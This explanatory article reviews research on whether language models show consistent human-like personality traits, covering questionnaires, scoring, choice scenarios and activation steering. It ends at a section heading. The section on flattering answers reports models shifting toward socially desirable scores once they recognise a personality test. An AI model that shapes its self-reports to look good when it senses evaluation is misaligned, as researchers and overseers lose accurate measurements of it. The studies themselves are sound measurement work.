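# Human-like personas in large language models: how consistent they are and whether changing a model's internal activations can shift them

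## Traits, personas and the inside of a language model

Large language models are programs that continue text, and the ones people talk to usually do so in a recognisable character that is polite, careful and quick to agree. Researchers call that character a persona, whether it is the default assistant or a part the user has told the model to play. A trait is narrower than a persona and refers to a tendency to respond in a characteristic way across many situations. Since 2022 researchers have given models the personality questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. They have also recorded what models choose in tasks and, more recently, changed the numbers that a model computes while it runs. The results of these studies do not always agree.

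A card game can show how a language model's description of itself may differ from its behavior. In the Columbia Card Task, a standard measure of risk-taking in people, a player decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, but a bad card loses points and ends the game. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) give language models a short text version that lists the number and value of each kind of card and asks for a single number from 0 to 32. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model gives itself the top rating for being "someone who is cautious", but chooses 24 cards when three of the 32 are bad. Its chance of avoiding all three is about 1 in 89. Han and colleagues warn that a model may report low risk-taking but act otherwise when it has to decide.

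One such case is weak evidence, since the self-description may have been meaningless, or one game may be a poor measure of caution. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), by contrast, most of the models tested stayed bolder or more cautious relative to the others across very different tasks. That finding is compatible with the card-game case because it only compares behavior across tasks. A model could be consistently bold in games and still describe itself as cautious.

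### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a model whose weights Meta has published for anyone to download ("open-weight"), has 32 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers. A layer does not replace the list it receives. It computes a correction and adds it:

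new list = old list + correction

The correction for one token depends on the lists of numbers for the tokens before it, so earlier text affects later text. Engineers call the running total the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

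A model therefore produces a questionnaire rating of "5" and a card count of "24" in the same way, by predicting likely next tokens. Researchers can read the probabilities of the possible answers directly instead of sampling a single answer. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, did this with four open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. Their risk score for the card game is log P(k > 16) − log P(k ≤ 16), where k is the number of cards turned over. The score is zero when the model gives the two ranges equal probability and rises as the model favours turning over more than half the deck.

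A model carries only its weights from one conversation to the next, unless the software around it supplies a memory. When a researcher gives the questionnaire and the game in separate conversations without such a memory, any agreement between the answers cannot come from access to earlier answers. In a shared conversation, the earlier answers are part of the text the model is continuing, so agreement is easier to get but harder to interpret. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can also add a multiple of a chosen direction to it and see which answers change, a method called steering.

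### Where the assistant persona comes from

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a sermon or a quarrel equally well and has no particular tendency to respond as a helpful assistant. Han and colleagues allowed for this in their questionnaires by ending the prompt for base models with "My rating is", so that a number would be the natural continuation.

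The next step is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model further on requests paired with good answers, and often on people's preferences between rival answers. This pushes the model towards one kind of speaker. Han and colleagues compared the self-descriptions of six base models, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 families, with those of their tuned versions. The base models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The tuned versions' self-ratings were higher for openness and agreeableness and lower for neuroticism, and on most traits they varied less when the researchers repeated the questions.

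The last ingredient is the system prompt, a text that the developer places before the conversation. It can be as short as "You are a helpful assistant", or it can describe another character at length. It serves only as context and does not change the model's weights. People disagree about whether the resulting assistant has a character or plays one.

### What psychologists mean by a trait

Most questionnaires in this field measure the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality. A person high in openness seeks out unfamiliar music, a conscientious person files their tax return early, and an extravert starts a conversation with a stranger on the train. An agreeable person gives way over who pays the bill, and a person high in neuroticism lies awake over a colleague's mild remark. Each trait is a scale, and most people fall somewhere in the middle.

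The Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) measures the five traits with 44 short self-descriptions, which the respondent rates from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Sixteen items are reverse-scored, so agreeing with everything does not by itself produce a high score. None of the items mentions risk. To predict play in the card game from inventory scores, Kocielnik and colleagues relied on the finding that human risk-takers tend to score high on extraversion and openness and low on the other three traits. The prediction depends on that association, which may not hold for a language model.

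Gordon Allport, who set out an early theory of traits in 1937, held that different acts can express the same trait. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, give agreeableness as an example: it may appear as emotional reassurance in one situation and as a cooperative compromise in another. Allport called such situations functionally equivalent for the person. On this view, a researcher cannot test consistency by counting identical acts and must specify beforehand which acts express the same trait. Otherwise, anyone could regroup the acts afterwards until they look consistent.

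Walter Mischel criticized the evidence for broad traits in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He drew on older work, including studies from the 1920s in which schoolchildren who cheated in one setting were often honest in another, and concluded that general traits do not predict well what a person will do in a particular situation.

Seymour Epstein replied that a single act, like a single exam question, is a poor measurement, and that psychologists should average over many. If any two single acts correlate at 0.20, the average of ten acts correlates with the average of ten others at about 0.71. Averaging improves forecasts of averages, but the next single act stays almost as hard to predict. David Funder and Daniel Ozer recalculated the effects in some famous experiments on the power of situations and found them equivalent to correlations of about 0.4, which made the supposed weakness of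 traits look less unusual. Mischel himself, with Yuichi Shoda, later looked for consistency in how a person's behavior varies across situations. A child who is reliably aggressive when teased and reliably calm when praised is inconsistent across situations but quite predictable.

In Funder's own framework, person, situation and behaviour explain one another. A person is a recurring pattern of responses, a situation is the cues and opportunities it offers, and an act gets its meaning from the combination. This matters for models in the card game, where Han and colleagues tell the model that its goal is to maximise total points. A high card count could then come from boldness, from obedience to the instruction or from bad arithmetic.

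### Self-report, informants and behaviour

Psychologists collect evidence about a person from several sources. Self-reports are people's answers to questions about themselves. Informant data come from someone who knows them, such as a teacher or a spouse. Behavioural data record what they do, in a laboratory task or in daily life. For research on risk, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures* further distinguishes propensity measures of attitudes, frequency measures of how often a person has actually taken a risk, and behavioural measures that present a risky choice on the spot.

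For a language model, self-report means its answers to questions about itself. A human reader or a second model takes the informant's place by rating the model's conversations. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) define behavioural data for models as choices, recommendations and completed tasks in concrete situations. They also vary the setting, which is the role the prompt gives the model: choosing for itself, advising a user, or carrying out a task.

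These measures need to be reliable and valid. A measure is reliable if it gives nearly the same result on another day or with the other half of its questions. It is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Researchers check this by testing whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing and predicts the outcomes it should. A reliable measure can still be invalid. For example, if a model asks for 24 cards every time because it miscalculates the odds, the number of cards is repeatable but doesn't measure the model's willingness to take risks.

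Behavioural tasks do not always measure traits better than questionnaires, even though they look more objective. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* found that, among pupils in low-income French schools, a behavioural task predicted relevant outcomes less well than questionnaires did. Teachers' ratings, which researchers had considered the worst method, correlated most strongly with behaviour and school results. So when a language model's questionnaire answers disagree with its behaviour in a card game, the game is not necessarily the more accurate measure.

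### How loosely the measures agree in people

Broad traits predict specific behaviours only weakly in humans, so it would be unfair to expect a closer match from language models. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, cite the usual figure from Mischel that correlations between the two rarely exceed about 0.20. Textbooks often put the ceiling at 0.30. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4 per cent of the variance. If both measures follow a bell curve, a person in the upper half on the trait has about a 56 per cent chance of being in the upper half on the behaviour, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

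Questionnaires and tasks meant to measure the same trait also correlate weakly, if at all. In *Decomposing Self-Control*, scores on a newly designed task correlated with self-reported self-control at 0.19, while three conventional tests (anagrams, the Stroop colour-naming task and a choice to delay a reward) showed no significant relation to self-reports. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* used a stop-signal task, in which people must suddenly withhold a response, and found that scores were largely independent of questionnaire answers. In *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response*, which put people at a simulated height in virtual reality, self-reported and behavioural sensation seeking did not correlate. These results come from individual samples, but the correlations fall between roughly zero and 0.20.

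Risk-taking has been studied most thoroughly. In 2017 Renato Frey and colleagues published an analysis of 39 measures of risk preference. According to the steering study by Kocielnik and colleagues, the questionnaires converged, but the behavioural tasks correlated weakly with the questionnaires and with one another. Frey's team still found a general factor. It explained about half of the variance, and factors for particular domains explained the other half, according to *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19*. *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components of human risk preference* reports that the general factor was also stable over time, with a six-month reliability of 0.85, higher than that of any of the behavioural tasks.

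Low reliability explains part of the poor match between questionnaires and tasks. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85 and a task only 0.50, their correlation cannot be expected to exceed about 0.65 even when both measure exactly the same trait, but that is still far above 0.20. Psychologists also point out that a questionnaire covers typical behaviour over months, while a task captures one moment and often a person's best effort. *Same same, but different* notes that the two also involve different mental work, since a task may measure reaction times while a questionnaire requires reflection.

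People's answers match their behaviour better when the question is as specific as the behaviour. In their questionnaire study, Kocielnik and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.47 in people between intending to do a particular thing and doing it. In this game, "I intend to flip cards carefully" is a better predictor than a general claim to be cautious. The benchmark for a model is therefore about 0.20 when the researcher asks about a broad trait and nearer 0.5 when the researcher asks about an intention.

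Even then the comparison is inexact, because human correlations describe differences between people. Kocielnik and colleagues computed theirs within each model, over about 54 combinations of random seed, system prompt and temperature (how randomly the software picks tokens), so their figures describe how one model's answers and acts vary together. Some explanations for inconsistency in people also don't apply to models. A model does not get tired, and a researcher who reads its probabilities directly avoids sampling noise.

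### Four tests for a trait

No definition of a "genuine trait" in a language model commands general agreement. The following tests are working criteria for sorting the evidence:

- The tendency repeats. The model gives much the same answer when a researcher asks again, rewords the question or uses a fresh set of items.
- It holds across situations. The model keeps the same profile of tendencies when the circumstances change, or when it moves from choosing for itself to advising a user or doing a task.
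- It predicts behaviour. Self-report and behavioural measures agree at least as well as they do in people.
- One internal change moves all its expressions together. Steering that makes the model describe itself as more daring also makes it turn more cards.

A model's behavioural tendencies can be highly repeatable and still vary between settings. Liu and colleagues built behavioural profiles of nine open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. Two halves of the same set of scenarios gave nearly the same profile, with an average correlation of 0.933. Between settings, the average correlation fell to 0.76, with values from 0.37 to 0.97. The tendencies depended partly on the role in which the researchers addressed the model.

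Psychologists can seldom apply the last test to people and mostly rely on correlations. A researcher can make the same change to a language model's activations during the questionnaire and during the game. If the model uses one representation of caution for both, both results should shift. If only one shifts, the model may have two separate representations, or a single one that its later layers use differently for ratings and for choices. The test is strict because even human risk-taking is only partly general, so a model could fail it in the way a person might. A model could also pass for the wrong reason. A direction that favours large numbers would raise the card count and any rating where a high number means daring, which is a good reason to include items where a high number means caution.

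## Questionnaire studies: what models say about themselves

To give a language model a personality inventory, researchers turn each item into a prompt, which usually contains the statement, the permitted answers and an instruction to pick one. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) puts the statements in the second person ("You love to daydream") and offers five answers from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". Other studies keep the inventory's wording and ask for a number from 1 to 5. The inventories vary in length. The BFI-44 has nine items on agreeableness, while the IPIP-NEO, a free inventory of 300 statements, has sixty for each of the Big Five traits.

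### Scoring the answers

One of the nine BFI items is "Tends to find fault with others", which counts against agreeableness. The researcher reverses it before averaging:

recorded score = 6 − rating

Four of the nine agreeableness items are reverse-scored, so if a model disagrees a little with one of them and answers 2, the researcher records a 4. The trait score is the average of the recorded scores. A model that answered 4 to every item would get 4 on five items and 2 on the other four, for an average of about 3.1. Without reverse-scoring, it would score 4.0 and look clearly agreeable.

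Reverse-scoring does not correct for a model's tendency to give flattering answers. Such a model would rate "finds fault" 1 and "is considerate and kind" 5. Reverse-scoring turns the 1 into a 5, so the model gets the maximum agreeableness score on both items.

Researchers can take a model's rating from its text or from its probabilities. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) used a program to find the rating in each reply, and discarded a whole run if any answer was unreadable or outside the scale. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) ranked the probabilities of the permitted answers for Google's PaLM models. For other models, they used software that restricted the output to permitted answers.

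These methods can give different results for the same model. Suppose a model assigns the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.45 and 0.25. Ranking the options gives a 4 every time, while sampling text at an ordinary temperature gives a 5 in about a quarter of the runs and an average of 3.75 over many runs. Serapio-García and colleagues chose ranking because others can reproduce it, but they concede that generated text may give a more realistic estimate, since people use these models to generate text.

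Giving a model an inventory once produces one score per trait but no estimate of the score's error, so researchers repeat the test. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so an exact repeat should give the same answers. Sandhan and colleagues found that it did for Gemini-1.5-Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave identical scores in three runs on only 87 per cent of items, and GPT-4-Turbo on only 84 per cent, because OpenAI's service is not fully deterministic. To learn more than exact repeats can show, researchers have to change the wording, the order of the items, or the character the model is told to play.

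### The case for stable profiles

Serapio-García and colleagues built their study on changes of this kind. They published a revised version of their preprint in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They tested 18 models: PaLM and its instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM versions, Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B with their tuned versions, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

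The researchers had each model answer as 1,250 simulated respondents, one for each combination of 50 short biographies ("I like to remodel homes"), five ways of introducing an item and five ways of describing the rating scale. Every respondent answered 419 items from the IPIP-NEO, the BFI and 11 scales of related qualities such as aggression and creativity. Each item went into a separate prompt, so no answer could influence another.

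The first thing to check was whether items on the same trait agreed with one another. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If they rise and fall together, the variance of the total is much larger than that sum. Ten items that each have a variance of 1 and correlate with one another at 0.30 give a total with a variance of 37, so alpha is about 0.81.

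Alpha also rises with the number of items. Sixty items that correlate at only 0.10 have an alpha of about 0.87, which most psychologists would call good. A high alpha shows only that the items agree with one another, not why they agree. Sixty flattering answers can agree as well as sixty answers that reflect real kindness.

Serapio-García and colleagues required at least 0.70 on alpha and on two other indices of reliability. On the IPIP-NEO, alpha across the five traits ranged from 0.95 to 0.98 for Flan-PaLM 540B, from 0.95 to 0.97 for GPT-4o, and from 0.75 to 0.93 for Flan-PaLM 8B. For PaLM 62B, which had no instruction tuning, alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67, though one of the other indices (McDonald's omega) was close to the maximum of 1. A negative alpha means that scores on the items tend to move in opposite directions. That would happen if the model's ratings rose and fell together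 regardless of what the statements said, because reverse-scoring would then make some items move opposite to the rest.

The tuned models' high figures need careful interpretation because the variance in the total score comes from differences between prompts to one model, rather than between people as in a human sample. Each prompt included a biography for the model to match, and one biography contains the sentence "I'm usually very shy." A high alpha means that when such a sentence lowers the rating on one extraversion item, it tends to lower the others too. This is good evidence that the model can play a part consistently, but only indirect evidence about the default assistant persona.

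How well the two inventories agreed varied widely by model. The average correlation between matching scales was 0.90 for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, 0.59 for Llama 2-Chat 7B, 0.28 for the tuned Mistral 7B and about zero for the base versions of Llama 2.

Matching scales should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scales for different traits, and the researchers wanted an average gap of at least 0.40. Flan-PaLM 540B (0.51) and GPT-4o (0.48) passed, but GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.28) did not. Its matching scales correlated at 0.84, which implies that scales for different traits correlated at about 0.56 in absolute terms, so its answers did not fully separate the five traits.

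Scores on the larger tuned models also correlated with related scales much as they do in people. For instance, agreeable respondents reported less aggression, and Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement. These results only compare one questionnaire with another, so the researchers also compared the scores with the personality that a text-analysis tool found in social media posts the models had written.

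#### How far a prompt can move the scores

In a second experiment, the researchers asked the models to take on particular personalities. They combined 104 adjectives, such as "talkative" and "lazy", with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to specify nine levels of each trait. In eleven of the twelve models tested, the requested level and the measured score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. Moving from the lowest level to the highest shifted Flan-PaLM 540B's median score by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4, compared with only 0.78 for the tuned Mistral 7B.

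Setting all five traits at once was harder. Flan-PaLM 8B's median agreeableness rose from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt set that trait alone, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when it set the other four as well. Scores for GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B still moved by at least 2.5 points on average when all five were set.

Scores that follow the prompt so closely suggest that the inventory picks up something about the character a model is playing. But it is hard to regard any one score as the model's own when a few adjectives in the prompt can move it from near the bottom of the scale to near the top. People can fake a personality test too, but psychologists would not normally treat the scores of people told to fake as a measure of their character.

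### Earlier answers change later ones

Serapio-García and colleagues presented each questionnaire item separately, without the model's earlier answers. In ordinary use, a model's earlier replies stay in the conversation, and two groups of researchers have studied what happens when they also stay there during a questionnaire.

Tosato and colleagues gave models the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item inventory of manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. Their main analyses used tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They asked the items one by one, kept the earlier questions and answers in the model's context, and repeated the test in 250 random orders at temperature 0. Order makes no difference when each item is asked separately, so this tested how much earlier questions and answers affect later answers.

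Larger models gave steadier answers, but even above 400 billion parameters the standard deviation of the answers to a single item exceeded 0.3 on the five-point scale. The paper treats this as a serious instability that may rule out "genuine behavioral consistency". For comparison, a model that answers 4 in nine runs and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. If such variations were independent across items, the average of nine items would have a standard deviation of only 0.1. They may well not be independent, because one unusual early answer can shift several later ones in the same direction. Still, a model's trait scores can be fairly steady even when its single answers are not, much as Epstein argued about single acts in people.

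Small models were much less consistent. When earlier exchanges stayed in view, answers to reworded items varied more for the 19 models below 50 billion parameters but less for four larger ones (by the paper's list, Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3 235B). The paper reports p < 0.001 for the four larger models. The signed-rank test it used cannot produce a value that low from four models alone, so the calculation presumably counted each question as a separate case. The finding describes those four models well enough, but it is weak evidence about large models in general.

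Sandhan and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about conversation history. They gave seven models a 120-item inventory three times, changing one feature of the prompt between runs, and counted the items on which all three scores matched. With random answers, all three would match on about 4 per cent of items.

| Model | Options reordered, items asked alone | Options reordered, earlier answers kept | Instruction reworded, items asked alone | Instruction reworded, earlier answers kept |
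|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 11.7% | 59.2% | 25.8% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 45.0% | 90.8% | 52.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 36.7% | 40.8% | 45.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.2% | 43.3% | 25.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.3% | 25.8% | 39.2% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.5% | 35.8% | 13.3% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 54.2% | 66.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% |

Keeping the earlier answers made every model more consistent when the order of the options changed. The results were mixed when the instruction was reworded, and Llama-3.1-8B became less consistent, which fits what Tosato and colleagues found in small models. The figures in the first column, where the items stood alone, are low. Reordering the options left Llama-3.1-8B with little more agreement than chance would give.

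Models may also answer more consistently within a conversation because they copy their earlier answers. To test this, Sandhan and colleagues altered the conversation history so that every earlier answer read "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", an option the models had chosen for only two or three of 120 items. Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B then chose that option every time, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it about 30 to 35 times. The researchers attribute the GPT models' remaining answers to an "intrinsic personality", but the test supports only the more modest claim that the content of the statement still affected the GPT models' answers, whereas the pattern of earlier answers overrode it in the other two models.

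Conversation history also changed the models' personality profiles. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, which the planted answers affected least, showed the largest shifts in Big Five scores when the items were asked in one conversation rather than separately. A researcher can therefore get two fairly repeatable profiles from the same model by using two reasonable procedures, and the scores don't show which profile is right.

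### Reasoning and rewording

Tosato and colleagues found that, in most cases, models answered less consistently when they reasoned before answering. The answers of GPT-OSS 20B and 120B varied more as the researchers raised the reasoning effort, and those of Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models (Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1) varied more with reasoning than without it. The researchers ran this experiment at temperature 0.6, so the written reasoning could differ between runs. They suggest that the models produce different justifications in different runs and then answer in line with them.

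In the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models, the probability of the chosen rating mostly rose at the same time. Once a model has written an argument for a 4, a 4 is a very likely next token. The probabilities in a single run would therefore make the model's personality seem steadier than before.

Tosato and colleagues rewrote questionnaire items to fit a language model's situation, and the answers varied about as much as before. A model has no obvious way to be "depressed, blue", for example, and may answer at random when asked, so they changed that item to "Focuses on negative aspects". The result counts against the idea that odd wording causes most of the instability, although the rewritten items have not been properly validated, as Tosato and colleagues acknowledge.

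### Flattering answers

Recent models tend to have similar profiles, which roughly match how job applicants would describe themselves to make a good impression. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), they score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism.

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha et al., 2024) tested for socially desirable answering by varying how many questions a model saw. With more questions, the scores moved towards the desirable end of each trait. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.20 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98. A shift of 1.20 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 88th.

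The researchers infer that a model can recognise a personality test once it has seen enough of the questions, and then answers more favourably. Earlier answers could also contribute by influencing later ones, since a longer list gives the model more of its own answers to continue. Under either explanation, the number of questions in the prompt changes the score, and reverse-scoring can't fully correct for this.

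Flattering answers also complicate the finding that larger models are steadier. Tosato and colleagues found that scores became more favourable as models grew, until some lay outside the usual human range. They point out that some of the apparent stability may be a ceiling effect, because an answer of 5, the top of the scale, can't vary upwards.

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) argue more broadly that response bias drives the answers of 56 instruction-tuned models more than any trait does. They report that an inventory's reliability can be predicted almost entirely from the share of its items on which the trait and the bias point in opposite directions. On this account, an inventory with few such items will look reliable because the bias pushes nearly every answer the same way. An alpha of 0.97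 on an inventory with many reverse-scored items is hard to explain by a tendency to agree with statements, but easier to explain by a preference for flattering answers or for answers that suit an assigned biography.

### The five factors do not reliably reappear

The Big Five came from patterns in people's answers. Someone who agrees that they are talkative is likely to agree that they are outgoing, but we can infer little from this about whether they are tidy. Factor analysis identifies a small number of underlying dimensions that account for the correlations among many items, and estimates how strongly each item depends on each dimension (its "loading"). In large human samples, five dimensions are usually enough.

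If a model has the same traits as people, its questionnaire answers should group in a similar way to theirs. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), prompted models to adopt different personalities and did not find the clear separation into five factors seen in people. The models also often agreed with opposite statements, such as being introverted and being extraverted. Peereboom and colleagues, in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024), compared people with three language models on two established questionnaires. They concluded that the questionnaires did not measure the same things in people and models, and that the traits might not exist in the models. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) reports a similar failure for OpenAI models under two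 styles of persona prompt.

Serapio-García and colleagues also ran an exploratory factor analysis and got a less negative result. More than 72 per cent of the IPIP-NEO items loaded on the factor they belong to in people for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but fewer than 45 per cent did for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct.

They also doubted that factor analysis suits their data, because it needs many respondents who differ from one another independently. Their 1,250 respondents shared the same 50 biographies, with slightly different instructions, and most of the biographies are about pets, jobs and food. If none of the biographies makes a model tidy or untidy, the answers will vary little in conscientiousness, which makes that factor hard to detect. So a failure to find five factors may come from the prompts as well as from the model. This objection is reasonable, but it applies equally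 to the high alphas, which came from the same respondents.

*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions about Big Five inventories: whether they describe models properly, whether they capture differences between models, and whether models' answers reflect human-like factors. If a factor is missing from the answers, an inventory could still distinguish two models. But calling the difference "agreeableness" would be misleading if the items under that heading no longer belonged together.

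### What the scores can be used for

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that answers to repeated questionnaires contain stable information about which model produced them. Models were easier to identify from their profiles within one language than across languages, so translating the questionnaire changed part of the result. The study's description of the profiles as neither arbitrary nor independent of the prompt seems about right.

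If a researcher fixes the model version, prompt, language, item order and scoring rule, others should therefore be able to reproduce the model's self-description. Researchers can use it to compare two models or to detect that an update has changed one. A high agreeableness score, for example, applies only to those conditions and does not by itself show that the model is agreeable in general.

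## Behavioural studies: how consistently models act across situations

Language models often decline to answer questionnaires. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, gave three human personality inventories to eight models, including GPT-3.5, Llama3-8B-instruct and Gemma-2B-it. The models refused 46 to 54 per cent of the items on average when they could reply in their own words, but refusals fell to about 3 per cent when the researchers described a situation and asked what to do.

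Described situations also require a model to make a decision, whereas questionnaires have it describe itself. But a free reply is hard to interpret. If a user mentions a messy kitchen and the model proposes to tidy it, the model may have a tendency towards order, or it may just be giving its usual kind of helpful answer. Liu and colleagues therefore gave models two options that they tried to make equally sensible.

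### The groceries scenario

In one scenario for Organisation, six bags of groceries are mixed together on the kitchen counter and floor. Under option A, the model leaves the food in the bags and takes out ingredients as it needs them. Llama-3.1-8B chose option B, which is more organised.

A similar scenario about thirty jumbled spice jars shows how the researchers balance the options. Option A leaves the jars as they are, because the ones in regular use end up at the front. Option B throws out the duplicates and empties and puts the rest in alphabetical order, so that each spice has a fixed place. The instructions for writing the scenarios forbid making one option merely careless or the other merely virtuous. The model writes "Choice: A" or "Choice: B" and explains its choice, and a program records the letter.

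One choice shows very little, so Liu and colleagues used 40 scenarios for each combination of 20 behavioural patterns and four settings, 3,200 in all. They took the patterns from five human inventories: three aspects of conscientiousness, five kinds of risk-taking, three ways of giving in to other people, four aspects of honesty and humility, and five forms of impulsivity. A model's score on a pattern is the percentage of scenarios in which it picks the option the pattern is named for. Llama-3.1-8B had these scores for Organisation:

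| Setting | Example scenario | Organised option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing for itself | Thirty jumbled spice jars | 75% |
| Everyday advice | How to shop for groceries | 87.5% |
| Advice on a task | How to manage 200 saved recipes | 97.5% |
| Carrying out a task | Turning raw meeting notes into something useful | 65% |

People who say that a model has a "consistent personality" may mean that it repeats itself, that it differs from other models, or that it behaves the same way across settings. These claims are independent of one another. For example, a model may recommend a shopping list every time, but every other model may do the same, and the same model may leave spice jars unsorted in a different task.

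### Repeatability within a setting

To measure repeatability, Liu and colleagues used a split-half correlation. For each model and setting, they randomly divided the 40 scenarios for each pattern into two sets of 20 and scored each set separately. This gave two profiles of 20 scores, one per pattern. If the model's choices depended on accidents of wording, the two profiles would differ. The profiles correlated at 0.933 on average.

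Twenty scenarios give a noisier score than 40, so this figure understates the reliability of the full set. The Spearman–Brown correction estimates what the correlation would be at full length:

corrected correlation = 2r / (1 + r)

For r = 0.933, the formula gives 0.965, while the paper reports 0.963. The difference arises because Liu and colleagues corrected the correlation for each model and setting before averaging. The formula rises less steeply as r grows, so this order gives a slightly lower result whenever the correlations differ.

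A high split-half correlation is easier to get here than it looks. Option B is always the more controlled, cautious or honest one. Seven of the patterns, such as Organisation and Sincerity, are named after the behaviour in option B, and the other thirteen, such as Financial Risk and Sensation Seeking, are named after the behaviour in option A. The seven models that Liu and colleagues went on to steer chose option A only 21.3 per cent of the time when unsteered.

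A model that picked option B 79 per cent of the time, whatever the subject, would score about 79 on seven patterns and about 21 on the other 13. Its two half-profiles would correlate at about 0.90, so most of the reported 0.933 could come from a general leaning towards the careful option, or even towards the letter B. That leaning is repeatable, but the correlation is weak evidence for 20 separate tendencies.

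TRAIT, a benchmark built by Lee and colleagues, examines single choices more closely. They used GPT-4 to expand 71 questionnaire items on the Big Five and the Dark Triad into 1,600 short descriptions, such as preferring sociable hobbies to solitary ones. GPT-4 also wrote five situations for each description, drawing on a large database of everyday events. In one, a person who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends has made the walks less peaceful, and asks what to do. Two of the four possible answers suit someone high on the trait, and the other two suit someone low on it.

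A model with a firm tendency would usually give the same kind of answer in all five situations. For agreeableness, the eight models did so for only 11.7 per cent of descriptions, and they split their answers three to two for 51.9 per cent. Five tosses of a fair coin would all match 6.25 per cent of the time and split three to two 62.5 per cent of the time. Answers on extraversion varied about as much, but for narcissism the models gave five answers of the same kind 61.2 per cent of the time.

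Lee and colleagues call the models' personalities consistent. The averages are consistent, because each trait score is based on 1,000 situations and varies by only a point or two by chance. Epstein's point about averages also applies here. Someone who knows a model's agreeableness score can predict how agreeable it will be on average over a thousand requests for advice, but will often be wrong about any one of them.

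### Differences between models

Liu and colleagues describe their profiles as model-specific. To support this, they would need to show that two halves of one model's profile are more alike than the profiles of two different models, but they give no figure for the similarity between models. The profiles of the steered models may be quite alike, since these models all chose option A between 17 and 26 per cent of the time before steering.

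TRAIT offers more direct evidence. Lee and colleagues used it to score nine models of the 2024 generation and found statistically significant differences between them. For example, GPT-4 was more agreeable than GPT-3.5. With 1,000 situations per trait, however, a gap of about four points is statistically significant, so models described as "distinct" can differ only slightly. GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet, the strongest assistants in the group, scored 86 and 87 on agreeableness.

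The clearest contrast was between the five models with instruction or preference training and the four base models:

| Trait | Tuned models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 78.3 | 66.7 |
| Conscientiousness | 91.0 | 81.7 |
| Openness | 56.3 | 67.8 |
| Extraversion | 32.8 | 46.9 |
| Dark Triad (average) | 9.3 | 27.0 |

The tuned models in TRAIT were lower on openness, whereas those in *The Personality Illusion* rated themselves higher on it than their base versions did. This difference could have several causes, because the two studies used different models and the TRAIT comparison mixes model families. Still, findings about how tuning affects models' self-descriptions may not carry over to their choices.

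### Changes between settings

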